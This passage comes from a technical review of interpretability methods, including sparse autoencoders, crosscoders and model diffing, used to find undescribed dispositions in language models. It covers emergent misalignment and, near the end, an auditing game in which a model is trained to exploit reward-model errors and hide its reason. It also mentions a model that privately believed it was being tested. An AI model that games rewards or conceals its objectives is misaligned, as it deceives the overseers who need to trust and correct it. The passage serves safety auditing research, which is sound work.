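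These results don't rule out a small shared subspace, because two directions at right angles can both lie within one. Nadaf extracted his persona directions separately for four subjects, and about 89 percent of the subspace for code lay within a core shared by all four. Blocking the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than a persona.

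Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a switch to a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. These results count against a persona that takes over equally in every conversation, but they are compatible with one that the model adopts more readily in familiar contexts.

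The effect may also be less stable than these comparisons suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that this apparent reversal was largely due to differences in response length. It concludes that evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment is limited.

*Delta-Crosscoder* ranked latents by how specific they were to the fine-tuned model, without using a misalignment score. It consistently found two latents. One controlled misalignment across three harmful datasets, and the other affected how often the model refused requests. Wang and colleagues' score would probably have missed the refusal latent, because their procedure discarded refusals before counting misaligned answers.

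## What a learned dictionary leaves out

Wang and colleagues could find only what GPT-4o's dictionary could represent. Its 2.1 million latents need not include one for every disposition, because a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations with only a few latents active at a time, and it can do that without representing each disposition separately. Several experiments have also found that dictionaries are incomplete, and that much of what a dictionary contains depends on chance and on its size.

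### What the training rewards

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent activities f(x), most of them zero. The decoder then adds up the matching directions to produce an approximation, x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. The function σ sets weak activities to zero, and b_dec is a *bias*, a fixed vector that the decoder adds for every token. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

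loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using latents. In one common version, S is the number of active latents and λ is the penalty for each. Other versions, including the one for GPT-4o, allow a fixed number of active latents per token.

Suppose a direction appears on a share p of tokens, always with strength s. A latent for it removes an error of s² each time and costs λ each time, so on average it reduces the loss by

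p(s² − λ)

A learned dictionary has a limited number of entries and is trained to reduce average reconstruction error. All else equal, an entry for a direction that appears a tenth as often as another reduces that error by a tenth as much, so rare directions may not get an entry.

A dictionary can also leave out a direction because it is always present. Suppose direction A appears on 1 percent of tokens with strength 10, while direction B is present on every token with an average strength of 3 and a variance of 1. The bias can supply B's average, so a latent for B would only need to capture the variation. It would reduce the average squared error by 1, the same as a latent for A. But B's latent would be active on every token and A's on one in a hundred, so B's would add a hundred times as much to the sparsity penalty. If λ is 1, A's latent reduces the loss by 0.99 and B's doesn't reduce it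 at all.

The dictionary's bias could therefore absorb a disposition that a model always shows to the same degree. Researchers would probably miss it there, because the bias has no activating texts for them to read.

A disposition can also be divided among other latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the same square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary's solution, even though it has no latent for "blue".

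The same could happen to evasiveness. A model might be evasive about everything, but more so about medicine than about cooking. The bias can supply the average evasiveness, while the medicine latent tilts slightly toward the evasive direction and the cooking latent tilts away from it. If evasiveness depends only on the topic, this reconstructs the activations exactly without a latent for evasiveness. If the medicine direction has length 10 and the tilt has length 2, the medicine latent's cosine with the evasive direction is only about 0.2, and anyone who read its activating texts would label it "medicine".

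The formula allows this, but we can't infer from it how often real dictionaries lose dispositions this way. A disposition that fine-tuning adds later should be easier to detect because the dictionary's bias is already fixed, so the new shift has to appear in either the latents' activity or the error.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson trained a dictionary on a Qwen model's activations, averaged over each whole turn of a conversation. A disposition that lasts through a 500-token turn then has to activate a latent only once instead of 500 times.

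In one example, an assistant claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents in an ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the turn-averaged dictionary was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. They were less useful for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74 percent accuracy compared with 95 percent for the ordinary latents. These results are preliminary, and averaging helps only with dispositions that vary from turn to turn, because one present in every turn could still go into the bias.

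### The error that remains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied what dictionaries fail to reconstruct. They ran two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 tokens of text and subtracted each dictionary's reconstruction from the activations to get its error. They then tested whether a linear formula could predict the error from the activation, fitting the formulas on 150,000 tokens and testing them on the rest.

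The errors were surprisingly predictable. Depending on the dictionary, the formulas explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the size of the error and 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the error vector. The researchers infer that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the extra latents were not concentrated on the tokens where the smaller dictionaries did worst.

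The researchers then split the error into a part the formula could predict and a part it couldn't. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size if the number of active latents per token did not change. Extrapolating the trend suggests that even a very large dictionary would leave some error of both kinds.

A new dictionary trained on the predictable part of the error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for one trained on the other part, and its latents were somewhat easier to describe. This suggests that the predictable part contains more concepts that the first dictionary had not learned. Both parts affect the model's behaviour, since restoring either one improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

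Engels and colleagues explain their results by treating an activation as a sum of directions that are only occasionally active, plus a dense remainder that doesn't fit into a few dimensions. A disposition that is always present and lies along one direction fits neither part. But they also suggest giving dictionaries a small "dense side channel", a few directions that can be active on every token without a penalty. That seems a natural place for a constant disposition to appear.

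A researcher could also search the error for a disposition, since the error is the part of the activations that the dictionary can't express. They could take the difference between the average error before and after fine-tuning, then steer with it, as in the residual test described earlier.

### Different seeds, different latents

A dictionary starts as random numbers set by a value called the seed. If training produced a list of the concepts a model uses, dictionaries trained from different seeds should be nearly the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

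They paired each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, using an algorithm that maximized the average similarity. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it contributes to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if both directions matched it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

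By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it, so larger dictionaries don't converge on a fixed list. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent.

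Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. An auditor who uses a single dictionary could miss a disposition just because of the random seed used to train that dictionary.

The latest results are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a separately trained dictionary, using several models and types of autoencoder. The stable latents accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

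The unstable latents did not reappear, but the subspaces they lay in did. For example, one dictionary might cover a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The best pairing gives cosines of 0.6, so neither latent would count as shared, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane. A 30 percent match therefore doesn't mean that the other 70 percent of the content is different. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling distinct latents from several seeds, and these explained as much variance as before.

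A disposition may lie in a region that every dictionary covers without matching the direction of any single latent. Steering with combinations of latents from that region might then find a disposition that steering with one latent at a time could miss.

### Latents made of other latents

Even a stable latent may not be a basic unit. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for a Gemma model. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Latents that improved it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that made it worse mostly repeated what was already there.

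Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, which had 768 latents. One of these represented the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's nearest latents had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it, and its reconstructions were considerably worse where the phrase appeared. The smallest dictionary therefore missed some information that the larger one captured, and was not just a coarser version of it.

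The researchers then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions were combinations of simpler ones. This "meta" dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to represent each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's components, it picked the right latent from five choices 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

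The meta-dictionary explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition leaves a lot out. Still, it shows why we can't determine how many dispositions a model has by counting latents. The count depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and one disposition might appear in dozens of latents, each combining it with a different topic. The same method might recover such a disposition. If the medicine, law and finance latents all share a tendency toward evasiveness, a meta-dictionary could learn evasiveness as a separate entry.

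### How latents get their names

A dictionary comes without names, and with thousands or millions of latents nobody can read all the activating texts. Researchers therefore automate the work:

1. A language model reads passages that activate a latent to different degrees.
2. It writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A language model then receives only this description and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent.
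4. The score measures how often the predictions are right.

Paulo and Belrose scored descriptions of the latents in two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, testing each description on 100 passages that activated its latent and 100 others. Guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. Latents that reappeared with more training seeds tended to have better descriptions.

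A low score doesn't show whether the latent responds to unrelated things, the passages were too short to reveal what they had in common, or the language model had no good words for it. A latent that is active on nearly every passage is also hard to score, because there may not be 100 inactive passages for comparison.

People who search a dictionary by its descriptions, as Vetter and colleagues did, have little use for a latent whose description doesn't work. Discarding every latent whose description scores below 0.62 would remove about 8,000 from one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries. A latent representing an undescribed disposition would very probably be among them, because the test measures whether a short description works. Human vocabulary can therefore still determine which latents people examine.

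Researchers could instead keep the low-scoring latents that reappear across several seeds. This would remove many accidental ones without requiring descriptions, and might leave few enough to test by steering.

Another option is to replace the list of latents with longer descriptions in ordinary text, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and both are trained with reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction accurate. The method needs no list of traits. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this.

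A text description can run to several sentences, so this method suits describable dispositions better than a short label does. But a disposition that the first model can't put into words would be left in the error. The training also doesn't require the text to be understandable or faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the descriptions became more informative anyway, but the two models could in principle learn to use some words in ways that mislead a human reader.

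### Steering with known concepts, or finding unknown ones

Some researchers doubt that dictionaries are worth using when simpler methods exist. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Gemma 2 models in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published descriptions of dictionary latents. For each concept, they assembled 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. They tested how well each method detected the concept in new text and steered a model toward it. A language model scored the steered answers on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero.

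In *AxBench*'s steering test, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the best methods included subtracting two averages, the calculation behind persona vectors. Dictionaries were not competitive on either test, even though every concept came from a dictionary's own descriptions. This was not purely an advantage, because a latent with an inaccurate description would fail the test even if nothing was wrong with its direction. *AxBench* also can't test latents that nobody could describe, since it starts from descriptions.

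*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng and colleagues accept that dictionaries may be worse for acting on known concepts. They argue that this is the wrong test, because steering and detection start with a concept the researcher supplies, while a discovery method is supposed to find the concept itself. They suggest using dictionaries to find unexpected concepts that bias a model's output or predict health outcomes.

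This seems a good answer to *AxBench*. Subtracting two averages can't suggest a contrast that nobody has thought of, however well it steers a model once someone has chosen the contrast. But a dictionary that reveals dispositions missing from a list of traits, such as sarcasm in GPT-4o, may still miss dispositions that nobody has described, particularly if the last step is to read the labels.

Some teams that developed these methods have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and now gives more weight to research that could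 help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include a growing need to investigate incidents of misbehaviour and concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. These reasons make safety work more urgent, but they don't show that dictionaries fail at discovery.

Other researchers have gone back to the network's own neurons, the individual units that compute its activations. Many had turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for this and that most neurons are understandable without a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons could be used to steer open models about as well as trained methods, and that they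 helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Neurons are part of the model, so they don't change with a dictionary's seed or size. But Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions, which brings back the problem with labels. A disposition might also be spread over many neurons, each with an accurate description that doesn't mention it.

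## Crosscoders: comparing models without a list of traits

Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on GPT-4o's base model and then applied it to the fine-tuned versions, so it may have lacked latents for directions that only fine-tuning created. A *crosscoder* is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Each latent has a direction in each model, and comparing the two directions helps show whether both models use the latent. Researchers can search this way without trait names, at least until they have to interpret the latents. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Later researchers found that the original version often made shared latents look exclusive to one model.

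### One activity and two directions

Suppose researchers want to compare a base model with the chat model that its developers made from it. They run both models on the same text and record the activations at the same layer, x for the base model and y for the chat model. From x and y together, the crosscoder computes a single activity fᵢ for each latent i, which is never negative. It then reconstructs each model's activations with its own decoder vectors, uᵢ for the base model and vᵢ for the chat model:

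x̂ = Σ fᵢ uᵢ + b

ŷ = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + c

Here b and c are biases, as in an ordinary dictionary. Training reduces

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is proportional to its activity multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors.

A latent that helps to reconstruct both models needs some length in both vectors. If it helps only with the chat model, length in uᵢ adds to the penalty for nothing, so training shrinks uᵢ toward zero. Researchers can therefore compare the two lengths with a score:

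R = ½ (1 + (‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) / max(‖uᵢ‖, ‖vᵢ‖))

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent "chat-only" if R is at least 0.9, "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Four invented latents show how this works:

| Length in base model | Length in chat model | R | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
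| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.975 | Chat-only |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | None of the three |

The score doesn't measure the vectors' direction. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with its base model, the two vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way. But for a few thousand latents, the vectors were almost unrelated or even opposed. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way there. Such a change could well be a new disposition, but a search limited to exclusive latents would miss it.

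### Shared latents that look exclusive

The Sonnet crosscoder had a million latents, and between four and five thousand appeared to be exclusive to each model. Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately interpret most of these. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that exclusive latents tend to be active on a large share of the text and to respond to several unrelated things. Someone searching for undescribed dispositions would hope to find latents that belong only to the fine-tuned model and resist description.

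Minder and colleagues used their own crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and found a more ordinary explanation for many such latents. There are two ways the sparsity penalty can make a latent look exclusive to one model.

They call one of these *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a latent has an activity of 1, λ is 1, and the concept it represents has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. If the base vector has length b, its part of the loss is (0.5 − b)² + b. Setting b to 0.5 reconstructs the concept perfectly but gives a loss of 0.5, while setting b to zero gives only 0.25. Training therefore shrinks the base vector to zero, but shortens the chat vector only from 2 to 1.5. The score R is then exactly 1, even though the base model represents the concept.

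The other is *latent decoupling*, in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together represent a concept that both models share. Suppose each model represents the concept with a vector of length 1, and its activity is 3. One shared latent adds 3 × (1 + 1) × λ, or 6λ, to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together add (3 × 1 + 3 × 1) × λ, which is also 6λ. The reconstructions are the same too, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the models seem to represent some concepts identically but use them on different occasions.

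To find the false cases, the researchers measured how much of a chat-only latent's contribution was present in the base model anyway. They looked for the multiplier β that makes

Σ ‖β fᵢ vᵢ − x‖²

as small as possible over many tokens. They then did the same with y in place of x and divided the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is present only in the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.5/2, or 0.25, although the vector lengths suggest that the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues call this test *latent scaling*. They also apply it separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its error. A concept that other latents have taken over appears in the reconstruction, while one that the penalty has removed appears in the error.

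In the Gemma crosscoder, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6. The latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were also much harder to describe. So some of the latents that human words didn't seem to describe were probably products of the loss function. Nobody has shown that this explains the ones in the Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder, but that crosscoder used the same kind of penalty.

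The remedy is to limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing vector length. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used k = 100. Shrinking a useful base vector to zero then no longer reduces the training loss, and splitting a shared concept between two latents uses two of the n × k places instead of one. The table compares the two versions on five pairs of models. An exclusive latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

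| Models compared | Exclusive latents, original penalty | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

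The BatchTopK version yields fewer latents that appear exclusive to one model, but more that are truly exclusive. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 Gemma latents with the highest R from each version, 301 of the BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 from the original.

The zeros in the last row are interesting because reinforcement learning is the kind of training most likely to produce a disposition without a human name. They could mean that the extra training only changed when the Qwen model uses directions it already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

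They also point out that BatchTopK favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK favours it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they let each model choose its active latents separately, they found more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not.

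### What chat training added to Gemma

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents in detail. Five concern refusal, including one for requests for harmful instructions, one for stereotypes about groups of people, and one that activates after the model has refused. Others respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, jokes, requests for summaries, and questions that need information the model doesn't have. One measures how long an answer the user wants.

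The researchers gave Gemma a question about making cheese and steered it with two of the refusal latents. With the harmful-instructions latent, the output included a statement that Gemma could not give instructions and a mention of safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, it included a warning about harmful generalisations about people. Both outputs still covered cheese-making. The two latents therefore produce different kinds of refusal, which a single vector for "refusing" would have merged.

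About 40 percent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. These latents can still represent behaviour. For example, one represents the model having just refused a request, and 97 percent of its activity is on template tokens. Discarding all such latents as formatting would remove ones like this.

Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the crosscoder captures. They put the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. Replacing the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations with its reconstruction of the chat model's closed 78 percent of the gap over nine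 tokens near the start of an answer, but only 59 percent over the whole answer.

Over whole answers, using the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed the gap slightly more. The part of the chat model that the dictionary missed therefore contains at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it captured. The dictionary does much better at the start of an answer, where a model decides whether to refuse or comply. A disposition that appears gradually over a long answer is more likely to be in the error, which has no latents to inspect.

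### Working with the difference directly

When two models have the same design, researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's. Subtracting the averages gives a single vector, which may mix a change in disposition with changes in topic and style. A *Diff-SAE*, one of two designs compared in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), is meant to separate these changes. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference y − x for each token. Anything that both models represent identically disappears in the subtraction, so all the latents can represent what has changed. A Diff-SAE doesn't have to divide its latents into shared and exclusive ones, but it also doesn't record what the two models have in common.

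*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead starts with a dictionary trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tunes the dictionary too and examines how its latents change. This method may be suitable when fine-tuning has altered an existing concept without adding a new one.

*Delta-Crosscoder* changes the crosscoder's loss to favour directions that differ between the models. The paper tests this method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which had learned such things as false facts, a word-guessing game or broad misalignment. The method reliably found latents that controlled the new behaviour. It did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only matched methods that use no dictionary.

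That result weakens the case for crosscoders when a model has changed in one narrow way. It is less informative about discovery, because the researchers knew what each model had learned and could recognise the right latent. A simple difference may be enough to identify one large change, but a dictionary should have more of an advantage when there are many unknown changes at once.

### Two models with different designs

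Subtraction doesn't work when the models have different designs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 2,880 activations per token at each layer, while the DeepSeek model that researchers compared with it has 4,096. Even when the numbers match, the first activation in one model need not mean the same as the first in another. A crosscoder avoids this problem because the models share only the activity of each latent, so the latent's two decoder vectors can lie in different spaces.

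Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. They first matched up the tokens, since "1989" might be a single token in one model and split into "198" and "9" in another. Their program extends the shorter piece until the text matches, then records each model's activations at the last token. It aligned about 99 percent of sample texts. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats.

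Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserved 5 percent of the 131,072 latents for each model. A reserved latent plays no part in reconstructing the other model's activations, so training does not push it to represent something both models share. In an artificial test with known exclusive concepts, this design recovered more of them than earlier crosscoders did, though it usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade-off in a safety audit, because further tests can remove a false positive but cannot recover a latent that the search missed. They had less success in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version.

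The most striking latents were political. One in Qwen controls how closely the model follows the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Other latents made Qwen bring up official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong or Chinese lending when asked "What's on your mind?" A latent in Llama made it assert American superiority. The DeepSeek model had a latent like Qwen's main one, but both models come from the Qwen3 family, so this is not an independent finding.

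In gpt-oss-20b, one latent made the model identify itself as ChatGPT, and another controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, but the model mostly invented them. The latent therefore seems to control the refusal rather than the model's memory of the text.

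The researchers tested the main Chinese and American latents by steering with each on 30 prompts and having a Claude model grade the answers. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. As another check, the researchers fitted a linear map between Llama's activations and Qwen's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to transfer latents between the models. Claude then judged how similar the steering effects were in the two models. All the political latents described above received the highest exclusivity score, 5 out of 5.

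These are convincing tests of what the latents do, but a high exclusivity score does not show that two models behave differently. A random sample of those scoring 5 included latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the phrase "building material". Both models also had exclusive latents for hacking, violence and attempts to bypass safeguards, although the models refused such requests in similar ways. Exclusivity describes how a model represents something, and two models can represent the same disposition differently.

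The results also varied with the random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder with three seeds. The main Chinese latent appeared every time, but the latents for America, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending each appeared only twice. A standard crosscoder found a broad version of the main Chinese latent and none of the others.

### What kinds of latents the searches found

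A latent that activates when a user says something false isn't enough to establish a disposition. The model might correct the user, play along or ignore the mistake, and finding out which requires steering. The table therefore separates latents shown to affect behaviour from those that only seem to detect a situation.

| Group | Latents | Evidence from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Traits on Chen and colleagues' list of seven | None | None |
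| Unlisted dispositions | Asserting American superiority, a form of nationalism (Llama) | Strong effect on 30 prompts |
| Describable dispositions | Following Chinese government positions (Qwen, DeepSeek); refusing on copyright grounds; identifying as ChatGPT (gpt-oss-20b); refusing requests as harmful or as stereotyping (Gemma) | Behaviour changed as described |
| Recognising a situation | False or missing information, jokes, personal questions, requests for summaries or rewriting (Gemma) | None reported |
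| Topics and formatting | Hiking trails, winter weather, leap years, line breaks in music journalism (Llama, Qwen) | Different effects in the two models |

Some of these placements are debatable. One could call the copyright latent "overcautious", an ordinary word, but a search for overcaution would probably look for a general tendency and miss one that concerns only copyright. That latent is the best evidence that crosscoders can find something nobody was looking for, because Jiralerspong and Bricken say they did not know about the behaviour beforehand, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political latents.

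None of these crosscoder studies reports a latent that changed behaviour in a steering test and still resisted description. But their procedures made such a result unlikely. Lindsey and colleagues found many latents that they could not interpret, but did not report steering with them. The latents that Minder and colleagues used for steering already had descriptions. Jiralerspong and Bricken removed the latents without good descriptions before they looked for interesting ones:

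| Stage | Qwen latents | Llama latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active often enough to study | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Description passed an automated test | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Claude flagged the description as important | 251 | 351 |

The description test removed 800 active latents from Qwen and 1,045 from Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that such latents may represent real patterns that are hard to put into words. The last stage reintroduced a list of human concerns through its prompt, which asked Claude to look for things like prejudice, censorship, deception and violence. Most of the latents Claude flagged were about harmful subjects. In Llama, for example, 40 percent were about sexual content.

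Testing the rejected latents would be practical. The researchers measured exclusivity by steering with each latent at 11 strengths on three open-ended prompts. Doing the same for all 1,845 rejected latents would take about 61,000 responses, fewer than the about 500,000 Claude queries used to label latents in each experiment. Starting with the latents that reappear under several seeds would reduce the work further. Three casual prompts would reveal only some dispositions, but any latent that consistently changed the answers would be worth testing on longer tasks.

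A disposition that is spread over several latents can also be missed even when each latent is described well, as in the earlier example of evasiveness. Jiralerspong and Bricken extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from Llama and compared each with all 131,072 latents. The closest matches had cosine similarities of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26, respectively, so no single latent accounted for more than about 14 percent of a vector's squared length. The latents nearest to the hallucination vector were labeled with terms such as formal or technical writing, corporate language and numbered lists.

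The researchers then built a version of each vector for Qwen by averaging the Qwen directions of the ten best-matching shared latents. When they added the hallucination version, Qwen invented plausible Nobel Prize winners. Someone reading the latents' labels one at a time would have had little reason to suspect a tendency to make things up, even though that tendency already had a name.

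## A hidden-objective audit: finding a disposition that has no ordinary name

Nobody knows how many dispositions the crosscoder searches missed, because there is no complete list of the dispositions in Llama or Qwen. An *auditing game* avoids this problem by having one group of researchers train a disposition into a model and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a disposition that English has no word for.

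### One objective behind many habits

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new answer. Training then pushes the chatbot toward answers the reward model scores highly. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a chatbot can raise its score by doing things people don't want.

The audit targeted a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited such mistakes. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, the researchers who trained it continued its pretraining on a corpus that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. The researchers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

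Many of the preferences are odd. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and to answers about sport that ask for the user's favourite teams. They supposedly give lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor, and very low scores to answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training, so a model that pursues high scores has a reason to hide that it does.

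The model was trained on text about the other five preferences but not trained to act on them, so they help show whether it learned one general objective or 47 separate habits. In the replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers made the model act on these five preferences more often too, while training on the high-scoring answers alone made it act on them less often.

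In another test, the researchers showed the models news articles that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the Haiku model's tendency to favour reward models' preferences over other sources' grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama model's tendency grew only slightly, within the margin of error. The evidence for a single general objective is therefore stronger for Haiku than for the Llama replication.

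One sentence is enough to describe this disposition: the model does whatever it believes reward models favour, and hides the reason. Researchers call it "reward-model sycophancy", but it differs from ordinary sycophancy because it includes behaviours that don't flatter the user, such as adding chocolate to onion soup or leaving out the advice to see a doctor.

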